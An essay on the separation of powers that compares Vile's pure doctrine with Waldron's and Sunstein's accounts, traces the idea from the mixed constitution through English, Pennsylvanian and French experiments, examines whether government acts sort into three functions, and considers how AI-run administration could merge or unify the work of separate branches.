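# Separation of functions, separation of persons, and checks and balances: three ideals and their fate under AI administration

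## Vile's pure doctrine and the three ideals inside it

The separation of powers is the constitutional principle that the power to make laws, the power to execute them and the power to judge disputes under them should not all lie in the same hands. James Madison, arguing for the draft United States Constitution in the *Federalist* papers, called the accumulation of all three in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 went further, stating that a society without the separation of powers has no constitution.

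The term "separation of powers" covers at least three ideals. Separation of functions requires that rule-making, execution and judging stay distinct. Separation of persons requires that nobody may belong to more than one branch of government at a time. Checks and balances requires that each branch can block some acts of the others, or that those acts need its agreement. A government can have any one of these without the other two, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for another.

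### Functions, branches and persons

Suppose an assembly passes a law that a standard loaf of bread must weigh at least 800 grams. An inspector from the ministry of trade visits a bakery, weighs a dozen loaves, finds that they average 740 grams and brings a charge. The baker answers that bread loses weight as it cools and that the law must mean its weight when it leaves the oven. A magistrate hears both sides, decides what the law requires, finds against the baker and imposes a fine, which the ministry collects.

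A function is a kind of governmental act, and the baker's story contains three. The assembly made a general rule binding on every baker (the legislative function). The ministry carried out the rule by inspecting, charging and collecting (the executive function). The magistrate decided a dispute under the rule (the judicial function). A branch is an institution to which a constitution assigns a function, and the branches here are the assembly, the ministry and the court. Branches are also distinct from the persons who hold office in them. In the baker's case, each branch performed only its own function and had its own officeholders, but the ministry could have written the weight rule itself, and the magistrate could have had a seat in the assembly.

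The word "power" obscures these differences. In *The Doctrine of the Separation of Powers and Institutional Theory*, the opening chapter of a standard history of the subject, Vile (1998) found five meanings of the word in the literature. It can mean the ability to attain ends by force or persuasion, the legal authority to act in certain ways, a function, an agency of government, or the people who make up the agency. So "the power of the ministry" could refer to its hold over frightened bakers, its legal right to enter their shops, the executive function, the ministry itself as one of the powers of the state, or the officials who work there. Vile thought having so many meanings made the word a liability, so he replaced it with "person", "agency" or "function" wherever possible.

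"Separation" is hardly clearer. Kavanagh, in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*, points out that separation can be absolute or partial, and that writers have used "separation of powers" for ideas that are not all compatible: three mutually exclusive functions, a ban on holding several offices, the independence of a branch from interference, and a system of interlocking checks. The last two conflict, since a branch is not free from interference to the extent that others can check it.

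### The pure doctrine

Vile's remedy was to set out an extreme version of the doctrine, free of neighbouring theories, and measure real constitutions and thinkers against it. Under this "pure doctrine", political liberty requires a government divided into a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. Each branch must keep to its own function, and no one may belong to more than one branch at a time. Each branch will then check the others, and no single group will control the machinery of the state. Vile granted that few people have held the doctrine in so strict a form and fewer have put it into practice.

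The first element of the pure doctrine is the existence of separate agencies. Vile thought that this alone might restrain government a little, even where the same people staff more than one agency. Different procedures bring different values, and colleagues, professional habits and traditions also have an influence, so an agency develops its own interest over time. An official who inspects bakeries one day and sits as a magistrate the next has to follow a different routine in court, which includes hearing the baker's side. Vile contrasted this with the totalitarian ideal, in which every part of the state is an extension of the party. Even totalitarian states fail to reach that ideal in practice, Vile added, because pursuing it causes too much inefficiency and rival centres of power grow up in the bureaucracy and in industry.

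The second element, separate functions, contains a factual claim and a recommendation. The claim is that every government performs the three functions, whether one person performs them all or many people share them, and that every act of government falls under one of the three. The recommendation is that each function should go only to its proper branch. Vile distinguished functions from the "tasks" of government, such as keeping the peace or building roads. Regulating bread is a task, and the state in the example needed all three functions to carry it out.

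The factual claim is the weakest part of the doctrine. Kavanagh notes that courts make rules of procedure and manage their own buildings, while legislatures settle disputes over contempt and breach of privilege. Kavanagh therefore rejects both the one-to-one match between branches and functions and the demand that each branch keep to its own function. This is an objection to strictly sorting acts among institutions, and it leaves open whether the person who wrote the bread rule should also decide if a particular baker broke it.

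The third element of the pure doctrine is separation of persons, which requires that the assembly, the ministry and the court have no members in common. Vile considers it the most dramatic element. It distinguishes true advocates of the separation of powers from people who merely accept that government has several agencies and functions.

### Negative and positive checks

The last element is the prediction that once agencies, functions and persons are separate, each branch will check the others. Vile called this a "negative" approach to checking, in which a branch is restrained only because another body holds a function. Suppose a majority in the assembly wants to ruin one baker. It can pass a harsh law on bread, but it cannot send the inspector or convict the baker. The ministry can inspect as often as it likes, but it cannot lower the permitted weight for the baker's competitors. No veto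 is needed, because any group that wants to turn the whole state against one person needs the co-operation of people it does not control.

This works only while each branch keeps to its own function. Suppose the ministry grows tired of the magistrate and starts to fine bakers on the spot. This violates the pure doctrine, but Vile observed that the doctrine does not explain how to restrain a branch that encroaches on another. It cannot easily provide a way, because it rules out the obvious remedies. If the assembly could dismiss the minister, or the minister could block the assembly's bills, each would be taking part in the other's function. A court could declare the fines void without going beyond judging, but the ministry collects the money, and the court has no means of its own to make the ministry pay it back.

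Constitution-makers filled the gap with positive checks, which are active powers of restraint that give one branch a limited part in another's function. Vile's examples are an executive veto over legislation and a legislature's power of impeachment, and he traced the idea to the older theory of mixed government, in which king, nobles and commons shared rule. Positive checks keep the basic division but make deliberate exceptions to it, and the United States Constitution rests on this combination. Checks and balances, in the usual sense, are thus a modification of the pure doctrine. The pure doctrine itself contains only negative checks, which are an expected result of the division and are not secured by any rule.

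Separation can also be partial in other ways. Eighteenth-century English theory allowed several bodies to share in legislation while keeping the other functions strictly apart. Parliamentary government allows some people, chiefly ministers, to sit in two branches at once, but does not allow the branches to have identical membership. Vile thought such arrangements still belong to the tradition, and that the useful questions about them are questions of degree: how many people may hold two positions, which people, and with what authority.

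### How the ideals come apart

Vile remarked that one can easily imagine distinct agencies with separate functions "manned by the same persons". In a small town, for example, the same twelve citizens might meet on Monday as an assembly to fix the weight of a loaf, go out on Wednesday as inspectors, and sit on Friday as a court. The functions and agencies are separate, and each agency has its own procedure, but the persons are the same. A baker accused of selling underweight loaves is protected only by the procedure, which requires the twelve to hear his defence and apply Monday's rule as they wrote it. That protection is worth something if they follow the procedure honestly, but if they do not, nobody else in the town is in a position to object.

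Kavanagh gives a milder case from Britain, where senior judges also sat as legislators in the House of Lords. Supporters of the arrangement held that the judges brought legal knowledge to law-making and stayed independent in court, largely because constitutional conventions led them to restrain themselves. Kavanagh would tolerate one person "wearing two hats" as long as that person keeps the two roles separate in their own mind.

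In the opposite arrangement, the country is divided into three districts, each with its own bread board, and no one sits on two boards. Each board makes the rules for its district, inspects the bakeries and fines the bakers. No board governs the whole country, but every baker faces a single body that is legislator, inspector and judge. Kavanagh argues similarly against the view that the separation of powers exists only to prevent concentration. If it did, a random distribution of powers among many bodies would be enough. Hardly anyone would accept that, because people also care which body decides what.

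Checks can also exist without the other two ideals. Two boards might each have complete authority over bread, but neither could act until the other consented. Each would then have a veto over the other's actions, although both would legislate, inspect and judge. The pure doctrine separates both functions and persons, but it has no positive check because its three branches are confined to their own functions and cannot veto one another.

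### Two other lists

Other writers have divided the subject differently. Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, lists five principles that people tend to run together:

1. The functions of government should be separate from one another.
2. No person, group or agency should hold too much political power (the division of power).
3. One governmental body must ordinarily concur in the actions of another, and so can check or veto them (checks and balances).
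4. Laws must pass two legislative assemblies (bicameralism).
5. Some powers belong to the federal government and others to the states or provinces (federalism).

Waldron reserves the name "separation of powers" for the separation of functions, and much of his article argues that it has a point of its own. Dividing power may require a much finer division than the three functions supply, such as a second legislative chamber or an executive with several heads. Some reasons for dividing power also make no sense when applied to functions. Rivalry between centres of power may be healthy, but it is hard to see what healthy competition there could be between making law and deciding cases. Separation of functions also allows a supreme legislature, provided that it does not try cases or execute its own laws, whereas anyone worried about concentrated power has reason to dislike such a legislature. And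 an agency that half resembles a court is as good a place as a real court to lodge some power or set up a check, so its mixed character is a problem only for someone who cares about functions as such. Waldron's own argument for caring about functions is separate and based on power reaching people in ordered stages.

Waldron also complains that Vile "spoils things a bit" by ending his definition of the pure doctrine with a sentence about checks, though he concedes that Vile had only negative checks in mind. The complaint is sound if the aim is to isolate functional separation, but Vile had the wider aim of stating a historical doctrine together with the benefit its supporters expected from it.

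Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It* (2025), splits the first of Waldron's principles into six prohibitions, two for each branch. The legislature may not exercise executive or judicial power, so in the bread case the assembly may not send out its own inspectors or convict a named baker. The executive may not exercise legislative or judicial power, so the ministry may not change the legal weight or impose fines without a court. The courts may not exercise legislative or executive power, so a magistrate may not announce a new weight for all loaves or direct raids on bakeries. Sunstein thinks all six are defensible, but that each needs its own defence because each rests on an empirical judgment about how particular institutions are likely to behave.

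The argument for the first prohibition shows what Sunstein means. When Congress makes something a crime, a different branch decides whether to prosecute, so two branches must agree before anyone faces punishment. This protects liberty if the executive is reasonably conscientious. If the executive is lazy, corrupt, or beholden to private interests, it may leave people exposed to harms that the law was meant to prevent.

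Sunstein's claim that the six separations have "nothing to do with checks and balances" is true of positive checks, since none of the six gives any branch a veto. But the need for two layers to concur does restrain the legislature, simply because another body holds the power to prosecute. This restraint is what Vile calls a negative check, though Sunstein describes it differently. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether separation includes checking comes from not distinguishing these two kinds of check.

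| | Pure doctrine of Vile | Five principles of Waldron | Six separations of Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of functions | Required | Principle 1 | All six |
| Separation of persons | Required | No entry | No entry |
| Checks and balances | Negative checks only, as an expected result | Principle 3 | Outside the list |
| Division of power | Part of the aim: no single group in control | Principle 2 | No entry |

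Neither of the later lists includes separation of persons as a separate item. This matters because the citizens in the town of twelve could observe all six of Sunstein's prohibitions to the letter on Monday, Wednesday and Friday without any separation of persons.

Vile's formula also presents separation as necessary for liberty, which gives it instrumental value, or value as a means to something else. A separate court, for example, is instrumentally valuable if it convicts fewer innocent people. Something has constitutive value if it is part of something valuable, as a hearing before an impartial magistrate might be part of living under the rule of law. Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, even if nothing further comes of it. Waldron doubts that a definition of separation should settle in advance why it is valuable, and writers disagree about which kind of value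 each ideal has.

### Four forms of unified AI administration

All these theories took for granted that government needs many people. A legislature, a ministry and a court each require a staff, and the staff of one will not think exactly as the staff of another does. AI weakens that assumption. *Superintelligence and Law*, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026)

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. According to a survey of how such agents may come to make, interpret and enforce law, they can already write legislation and even constitutions, interpret contracts and produce opinions like those of judges.

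Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (2026) announces that the United Arab Emirates intends to move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Work that separate people used to do could become unified in four ways, which affect the three ideals differently.

In the simplest form, one AI system would do everything. It would set the weight of the loaf, read the data from the baker's scales, decide whether the baker had broken the rule and deduct the fine. No government works like this. The nearest project is perhaps the Regulatory Intelligence Office, which the UAE cabinet approved in 2025. According to the Dubai Media Office, it will use AI to connect all federal and local laws with judicial rulings, executive procedures and public services, and the system will regularly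 suggest changes to legislation. This would bring information from all three functions into one place, but the system would not enact the changes it suggests.

In another form, copies of one model hold separate offices. A model is a trained AI system, and an instance is one running copy with its own instructions and memory. One instance might draft the bread law, a second inspect and a third judge, with no shared memory and no way to communicate. On an organisation chart, this looks like full separation of functions and of office-holders. But it separates persons only if three instances of one model count as three office-holders rather than one, a question that never arose with human officials.

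People may also keep all the offices but rely on a single provider, the company that supplies and updates the model. The legislator, the inspector and the magistrate remain three different people, but each consults the same product before acting. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, announced terms that would have made this possible, offering Anthropic's Claude models to all three branches for one dollar, with use by Congress and the judiciary "pending their approval" (GSA, 2025). Such an offer leaves every constitutional office in place but gives one company a role in the daily work of all three branches. If they all use the same model, this form comes close to the previous one.

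In the remaining form, one official directs AI throughout a single branch, the executive. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and public statements. Every agency would pass its memos and recommendations through the model, which could supply a presidential "opinion" on matters that no president has time to consider, such as wetland permits or organic labels. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents that replace civil servants and obey the president completely. Congress and the courts would keep their functions, members and formal checks, but the executive would no longer have the inspector who drags out the paperwork or tells a newspaper because he thinks the case against the baker is unfair.

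## From the mixed constitution to separated functions

An inspector who uses his own judgment can restrain the government by dragging out a case he thinks unfair. The oldest theory of divided government, the mixed constitution, also relied on people with reasons to resist, but it divided the work of governing among social orders such as king, nobles and commons. The idea of dividing government by function grew out of this theory in England in the 1640s and 1650s, when civil war removed two of the orders and made a mixed constitution impossible.

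### Rule shared among social orders

Politics in the Greek city-states was a long contest between supporters of rule by the many and rule by the few. According to Levy's *The Separation of Powers and the Challenge to Constitutional Democracy* (2020), Aristotle established in Western thought the idea that the best attainable government might combine elements of rule by one person, the few and the many. In the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius used this idea to explain Rome's successful expansion across the Mediterranean. Two consuls, who served for a limited term, were the monarchical element, the Senate was the aristocratic one, and the popular assemblies were the democratic one. This system arose from political struggles rather than design. Nobles overthrew the kings, and about a century later the common people began to force their way into the institutions.

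Under the theory of the mixed constitution, each order of society takes part in every kind of public business, so any of them can block a measure that would ruin it. Levy calls this a pooling of powers and says that "to mix is not to separate". In *Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers*, Vile (1998) thinks this theory partly conflicts with the separation of powers, because it has the orders act jointly, while separation confines each branch to its own function.

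Even in Rome, the parts of government did not match the social orders exactly. The consuls were elected, and Vile, citing the classicist Kurt von Fritz, says their interests were inseparable from those of the aristocracy. The "monarchical" part was therefore an office that represented no class of its own. Vile sees this as the pattern for later theories of checks and balances, in which an institution can be a check whether or not it represents anyone in particular.

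The theory of the mixed constitution was commonplace in England by the 1640s, and its best-known statement there came from Charles I. On 1 June 1642, a few months before the civil war began, Parliament sent him nineteen demands. The two Houses wanted to approve his councillors, his chief judges, the commanders of his forts and the tutors of his children, and to decide whether newly created peers could sit in Parliament. Charles refused in *His Majesties Answer to the Nineteen Propositions of Both Houses of Parliament* (1642).

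He starts from the strengths and weaknesses of the three simple forms of government. Monarchy unites a nation against invasion and revolt, but it can become tyranny. Aristocracy brings able people together in council, but they split into factions. Democracy gives liberty and the courage that comes with it, but also tumult and violence. He claims that England had the advantages of all three without the drawbacks, as long as they stayed in balance.

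Charles then listed what each order did. King, Lords and Commons made the laws together, each with a free vote. The king governed under those laws, making war and peace, choosing officers and judges, and granting pardons. Only the Commons could propose taxes and impeach the king's servants. These powers stopped him from using his own to enrich his favourites, but the Commons were "never intended for any share in government". The Lords had judicial power and stood as "an excellent screen and bank between the prince and people", able to help either against the other. Charles argued that Parliament could already punish ministers, and that if it could also appoint them, the king would have nothing left to do but look on. He predicted that the Lords would fall next and that the common people would then turn on the Commons, ending in "a dark equal chaos of confusion".

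This went beyond the ancient theory, because each order had its own work as well as a share in law-making. According to the editor of Charles I's *Propositions Made by Both Houses of Parliament ... with His Majesties Answer Thereunto* (1642), two moderate advisers, Sir John Colepeper and Viscount Falkland, wrote the reply, and Colepeper's passage on the constitution made the king one of three estates instead of a ruler above them. Royalists had to argue from this large concession, although another adviser had tried to delay the reply's publication and it is unclear whether Charles had read the passage closely.

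### Why the civil war needed a theory of functions

When the war began, English writers already distinguished between functions of government, but usually only two, making law and "executing" it. "Executing" mostly meant what we now call judging, since ordinary people met the government chiefly in the courts. Three centuries earlier the Italian writer Marsilius of Padua had assigned the two functions to different hands, but Vile points out that he did so for efficiency. The idea that keeping functions apart could limit power was still missing.

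The first step towards separated functions came from attempts to save the mixed constitution. In 1643 Philip Hunton, a supporter of Parliament, proposed that the king should head the executive and temporarily stop using his veto over legislation. As Charles refused to compromise, others wanted the veto abolished permanently. In 1647 the Commons resolved that the king had a duty to assent to whatever laws the two Houses judged good for the kingdom. A king who must accept every law and then carry it out is an officer with a function and no longer shares in government as an order of society.

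Taken alone, that reasoning leads to an all-powerful Parliament, and for several years England had something close to one. The Long Parliament, which first met in 1640, governed through committees that confiscated property, summoned people and dealt with them summarily. Many of its supporters concluded that an assembly could be as tyrannical as a king. John Lilburne, a leader of the radical Levellers, had clashed with these committees. In 1649 he argued that the House of Commons had authority to make law but none to execute it. Lilburne accepted that Parliament could set up courts, but only if no judge was a member of the House and the courts' authority was general, not aimed at particular individuals. Vile considers this a major step from the old demand that laws be general to a demand that the legislature keep out of particular cases altogether.

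Two other writers gave reasons for separating the functions. In 1649 John Sadler, a lawyer later appointed to head a Cambridge college, argued that law-makers who try people for breaking their laws are judges in their own cause. *The Royalists Defence* (1648), probably by the lawyer Charles Dallison, took as its central theme the separation of three functions: the king governed, judges declared the law, and Parliament made new law. It argued that subjects could be sure of their legal position only while the three functions remained separate, because a body that held them all could change the law while applying it. But the book still gave the king a part in legislation, so it belongs partly to the older theory.

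In 1649, the execution of Charles I and the abolition of the House of Lords removed the monarch and the aristocracy from England's mixed constitution. If all authority came from the people, there were no social orders left to balance against one another, and the obvious remaining way to divide government was by the kind of work it did. England's first written constitution, the Instrument of Government of 1653, gave law-making to a Parliament and administration to a Lord Protector, Oliver Cromwell, with a council. Cromwell could delay a bill for twenty days but could not stop it.

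The official defence of this constitution, *A True State of the Case of the Commonwealth* (1654), was probably written by Marchamont Nedham, a journalist who, Vile notes, wrote for any cause that paid. Nedham called it "the grand secret of liberty and good government" to keep the legislative and executive powers in separate channels, except in a temporary emergency. He thought it bad for one person to hold both powers and worse for an assembly to do so, because members of a crowd can more easily escape responsibility. He therefore held that Parliament should not administer justice and that soldiers should not make the rules they enforce. He repeated the argument in *The Excellencie of a Free State* (1656). Vile regards the 1654 tract as very close to the pure doctrine, although it distinguishes only two functions and contains little on the independence of judges.

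In practice, the separation was less complete. Cromwell could issue ordinances between sittings of Parliament, which in effect let him rule without its prior consent. John Lambert, usually named as the Instrument's main author, sat both in Parliament and on the executive council. Nedham also offered no way to settle a quarrel between Protector and Parliament, although neither could govern without the other. A more monarchical constitution replaced the Instrument in 1657, and the monarchy returned in 1660.

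### The balanced constitution and Montesquieu's chapter

The restoration of king and Lords brought back the mixed constitution, but twenty years of argument had changed it. Writers now accepted that the king was subject to law and that carrying out the law was different from making it. The theory that followed, the "balanced constitution", dominated eighteenth-century England. King, Lords and Commons shared the power to legislate, and each also had separate powers to defend itself. John Locke had moved toward this theory in the late seventeenth century by combining a division between legislature and executive with a royal veto.

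The combination left open how independent the parts should be, and this came into dispute with the Peerage Bill of 1719. The ministers behind the bill controlled the House of Lords and wanted to keep that control, so they proposed to fix its size at 235 and let the king create new peers only when old titles died out. Supporters argued that the Lords could not hold the balance if a king could swamp them with new members. Opponents, led by Robert Walpole, answered that a House nobody could influence would be an unrestrained aristocracy. The essayist Richard Steele added that if the parts were wholly independent and each stood firm, the constitution would have no way to break the deadlock. Vile sees the quarrel as anticipating later American and French disagreements.

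Walpole's later conduct in office was consistent with his case against the bill. As chief minister he managed the Commons by giving members offices and pensions, and his defenders held that government could not work if its parts were completely independent of one another. His leading critic, Viscount Bolingbroke, replied that the parts can depend on one another only if each is independent first. Once ministers have bought the Commons, the dependence runs one way and the balance is gone, even though every institution keeps its formal powers. Campaigners repeatedly tried to exclude officeholders from the Commons for this reason. An act of 1701 would have excluded them all, but Parliament repealed that clause before it took effect.

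Montesquieu, a French nobleman and former judge, drew on Bolingbroke and Locke for the chapter on England in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Book XI, chapter 6. Much of the chapter describes the balanced constitution, in which the monarch has a veto and two chambers, one for the nobility and one for the people, can each reject the other's proposals. According to Vile, Montesquieu changed this theory in several ways. He made judging a third function, equal in standing to the legislative and executive functions. He placed the king outside the legislature, as a separate executive with a limited say in law-making, whereas English writers counted the king as part of Parliament. He also moved ordinary judging from the House of Lords to juries, drawn from the people for short periods and not tied to any class or profession.

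Levy gives a different account of the courts. In his reading, Montesquieu matched each function to an order, giving legislation chiefly to the Commons, execution to the king, and the judicial power that mattered constitutionally to the Lords, who heard final appeals and tried impeachments. Judges would then have the social standing to defy a king, as the noble judges of the French *parlements* (high courts) sometimes did. Levy's reading fits impeachments and the French courts, in one of which Montesquieu had presided. For everyday trials, the chapter supports Vile. Montesquieu called the power of judging "in some way null" because no social force stood behind it, so his ordinary court could neither check nor rival the other branches.

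Montesquieu made functions so prominent that readers could adopt his division of functions without the social orders. He also offered little guidance on deadlock, assuming that events would force the three bodies to act together.

### Pennsylvania and France

Both parts of the balanced constitution, mixed government and separated functions, had admirers in the American colonies. As relations with Britain broke down, colonists increasingly appealed to separated functions in their complaints about royal governors, and independence removed the king and any prospect of a nobility. Pennsylvania went further than most states because it underwent a revolution in its own politics alongside the revolt against Britain. The 1776 pamphlet *Four Letters on Interesting Subjects* rejected balancing different interests within a legislature, on the ground that a state should have one interest made up of every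 sort of person.

In France the attack on aristocracy had a similar effect. The assembly that wrote the constitution of 1791 rejected a version of the English system, with a senate appointed for life and a full royal veto. It also rejected the Count of Mirabeau's proposal to let ministers sit in the legislature, where deputies could question and work with them. Its leading theorist, the Abbé Sieyès, held that the nation was a single body that delegated making laws to one set of agents and carrying them out to another. He thought checks between the agents were unnecessary because the people could meet in a convention and take back any power that an agent abused.

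| | Pennsylvania, 1776 | France, 1791 | France, 1795 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | One chamber | One chamber, elected every two years | Two chambers |
| Executive | Council of twelve, elected by the people | King and his ministers | Directory of five, chosen by the legislature |
| Overlap of persons | No assembly member on the council | No deputy could become a minister until two years after leaving | No member of the legislature could be chosen as a director |
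| Means of restraint | Elected Council of Censors to review the constitution's working every seven years | Royal veto that could only delay; impeachment of ministers | Impeachment of directors; no executive veto |

In Pennsylvania the one-chamber assembly soon did the work of the other branches. The Radicals, who had written the constitution, controlled the assembly for much of the period and used it to interfere in executive and judicial business. The parties also competed for control of the Council of Censors, which was meant to guard the boundaries between the branches. When it met in 1783, the Radicals' opponents, the Republicans, had a majority and proposed to bring back some of the old checks. The Radicals won control of the council in June 1784 and drew up a long list of abuses, but included only those committed while the Republicans were in power. They concluded that the constitution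 was sound and that the men in office were at fault. In Vile's view, the pure doctrine was weak because it relied on an intellectual distinction between functions to keep the branches within bounds and on elections to enforce it, whereas mixed government had opposed power with power.

The French constitution of 1791 lasted less than a year. The king had tried to flee the country before he accepted it, and he used his veto almost as soon as the new assembly met. The assembly began to supervise the executive in detail through committees. Further vetoes and an insurrection in August 1792 ended the arrangement, and a National Convention took over every kind of government business.

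The Convention's treatment of ministers shows how little separation of persons can achieve alone. In September 1792 it ruled that no deputy could hold any other public office, and it refused to let deputies become ministers even if they resigned their seats. Georges Danton asked for an exception in 1793 so that the two bodies could work more closely, and a colleague answered that men holding both powers would be dictators. Although no one sat in both branches, the ministers had become clerks who submitted every decision to the deputies' committees, and in April 1794 the Convention abolished their posts.

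The 1795 constitution was meant to prevent another Terror. It divided the legislature in two and gave the new Directory no part in making law. When one deputy suggested an executive veto on the American model, others protested fiercely. Sieyès had by now changed his mind about the need for internal restraints. "Unity alone is despotism, division alone is anarchy", he told the Convention, and he proposed separate bodies to suggest laws, criticise the government and hear complaints that the legislature had broken the constitution. The deputies found the scheme too complicated. The constitution they adopted had no procedure for resolving a conflict between the directors and the legislature. When conflict came, a majority of the directors settled it by a coup d'état in 1797, and Napoleon took power within a few years.

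Vile concludes from this record that the pure doctrine has "uniformly failed" as the sole basis of a stable government. He argues that it failed because it has no remedy when one branch takes over another's work or when two branches refuse to co-operate. He also argues that it assumes deciding to act and carrying out the decision are separable, and so leaves no proper place for the discretion that every executive needs.

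The history supports the first two reasons better than it supports the word "uniformly". All these experiments took place during revolutions, when other constitutions might have collapsed too, and Vile thinks the system of 1791 had little chance in the circumstances. The texts were also not perfectly pure, since the French king's delaying veto was a positive check, and it inflamed the conflict. But the texts in England, Pennsylvania and France all required the branches to stay apart without providing an effective way for one branch to stop another that did not.

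### What the social orders had supplied

In a mixed constitution, each check has a constituency. The Lords will resist a measure against the nobility out of self-interest, because it would harm them, their heirs and their friends. Levy stresses that Montesquieu valued even privileges that were hateful in themselves, since nobles who insisted on them were hard to intimidate. A branch defined by its function has no such constituency, because no class of people has an interest in keeping execution distinct from legislation.

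Suppose that the members of the assembly, the ministry and the court in the bread case all come from families who own wheat fields. The assembly passes a rule that bakers must buy local grain at a high fixed price, the ministry enforces it, and the court applies it fairly to every baker. The functions are separate and nobody holds two offices, yet no one in government has a reason to object. A chamber representing the bakers and their customers would have voted the rule down.

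The older theory fails in a different case. Suppose that king, Lords and Commons all dislike a particular baker and agree to ruin him. No order loses anything by this, so none refuses its consent. Because the orders act jointly in everything, they can condemn him as easily as they can pass a law. The negative checks in a division by function protect him better, whatever order he belongs to, without giving anyone hereditary power. A republic could adopt such a division, as Pennsylvania did, whereas a mixed constitution in the old sense would first have needed a nobility.

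Class still played a part in the new theory. Vile observes that the theory's supporters often expected the poor majority to capture the legislature, and valued the other branches partly because they could restrain it. But a check does not always need the support of a separate class. As early as 1679 the church elders of Massachusetts described a government in which magistrates and freemen had distinct powers, although the magistrates were elected. In Vile's view, the idea that bodies chosen by the same people can restrain one another was a distinctively American contribution. That idea did not explain why officeholders chosen by the same voters would resist each other. James Madison's answer was to tie their personal ambitions to the powers of their offices.

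## Can government acts be sorted into three functions?

Madison expected officeholders to defend the powers of their own offices, which they can do only if they know which powers those are. He admitted that nobody could say exactly. In January 1788 he wrote in *The Federalist 37* that "no skill in the science of Government" had yet defined the legislative, executive and judicial provinces with enough certainty, and that questions came up daily that puzzled the greatest experts. Later critics turned this difficulty into an argument against separation of functions itself, the indeterminacy objection. It has three premises:

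1. Whoever applies separation of functions must be able to tell which of the three functions a given act belongs to.
2. Many acts fit two of the classes, or none.
3. No principled test settles where those acts belong.

If all three are true, the ideal gives no guidance about such acts. Magill's *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* (2001) makes the fullest case for the objection and concludes that courts and scholars should stop reasoning in terms of three powers.

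Samahon (2018) observes in *Characterizing Power for Separation-of-Powers Purposes* that every American separation-of-powers case soon raises the question of what kind of power is at stake, and that the Constitution uses the terms "legislative," "executive" and "judicial" without defining them.

### Acts that fit two classes, or none

Suppose the bread law leaves the details of weighing to the ministry, which issues a regulation requiring bakers to weigh their loaves one hour after baking. The regulation binds every baker, as a law would, but it also carries out the assembly's law. Licences are similarly hard to classify. Magill gives the example of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams when it finds them "in the public interest". When it chooses among applicants, the commission implements a statute, but it also determines what each applicant may lawfully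 do.

Judges make rules too. If the baker appeals and a higher court holds for the first time that the law refers to a loaf's weight as it leaves the oven, the court decides one case and also gives every other baker a new rule. A pardon fits none of the classes well. A president who releases the baker from the fine is not making a rule, carrying one out or deciding a dispute about what the law requires.

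Treaties are even harder to sort, because one may promise a foreign state military help while another sets rules on imported flour that bind every miller at home. In 1793 Americans disagreed over who should decide whether a defence treaty obliged them to fight alongside France. Madison held that only Congress could interpret the treaty, because Congress has the power to declare war. He added that the same act "cannot possibly belong to the two departments" (quoted in Rosen, *From Exclusivity to Concurrence*). He was now treating the boundaries as sharp, though he had admitted five years earlier that they were obscure.

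Foreign affairs as a whole may fall outside the three functions. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke listed a legislative power, an executive power and a "federative" power over war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with people outside the commonwealth. Locke reasoned that citizens leave the state of nature, in which people have no common government, only in relation to one another, and that their society remains in it in relation to everyone else. Laws made in advance can direct how officials treat citizens but are much less useful for dealing with foreigners, whose plans and interests change, so Locke left foreign affairs to the prudence of whoever held the federative power. On this account, making an alliance is neither laying down a general rule nor carrying one out, and Vile's pure doctrine is wrong that every act of government falls under one of three headings.

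Yet Locke did not want to give the executive and federative powers to different people. Both powers need the force of the whole society, and he thought that dividing this force between people who might act independently would lead to "disorder and ruin". A real difference between two functions is therefore not enough to justify separating them.

Madison gave three reasons for the obscurity: the thing itself is indistinct, human minds are weak and words are inadequate. He noted that naturalists had never found the exact line between plants and animals. He believed that nature's lines were perfectly accurate and that naturalists missed them only because human perception is imperfect, but that human institutions are themselves partly blurred. If he was right, there is no precise border between legislation and execution for further study to find. Madison made the point to lower his readers' expectations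 of the convention that drafted the Constitution, and he did not give up on classification. A few weeks later, in *The Federalist 48*, he treated protecting each branch from the others as harder than sorting the powers "in theory".

### Content, body and procedure

There are three main ways to settle the doubtful cases. The content test counts an act as legislative if it lays down a general rule rather than dealing with particular people. The body test classifies every act by the institution that performed it. The procedural test, in its simplest form, counts an act as legislative if it went through the steps for enacting a law, judicial if it came out of a contested hearing, and executive otherwise.

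| Act | By content | By body | By procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's regulation on weighing bread | Legislative | Executive | Executive |
| Licence that the ministry grants after rival bakers argue at a hearing | Executive or judicial | Executive | Judicial |
| Appeal court's new precedent | Judicial for this baker, legislative for the rest | Judicial | Judicial |
| Treaty that a president makes with a senate's consent | Legislative if it sets general rules, otherwise unclear | Executive and legislative together | Executive |
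| Pardon | None of the three | Executive | Executive |
| Assembly's statute fining one named baker | Judicial | Legislative | Legislative |

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), US Supreme Court justices used all three labels in deciding whether one man could stay in the country. Wurman (2022), in *Nonexclusive Functions and Separation of Powers Law*, treats the case as a prime example of the confusion. The attorney general had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation on grounds of good character and extreme hardship. A statute let the House of Representatives overrule such decisions, and the House overruled Chadha's and five others without discussion. The majority held that the House had legislated, because it had changed people's legal rights, and so it needed the Senate's agreement and had to present the measure to the president. The attorney general had changed Chadha's rights too, but the majority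 called that act executive, presuming that the executive branch acts in an executive capacity. Justice Powell thought the House had acted like a court, because it had decided whether six people met the terms of a statute and had made no general rule. The majority thus relied partly on the body test, and Powell relied on the content test.

The U.S. Supreme Court split in a similar way in *Arlington v. FCC* (2013), a case about how far judges should defer to the Federal Communications Commission, which both makes rules and decides cases. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that agencies' work takes "legislative" and "judicial" forms but classed all of it as executive (quoted in Above the Law, 2013). Chief Justice Roberts replied in dissent that agencies exercise all three powers "as a practical matter" (quoted by UC Davis School of Law).

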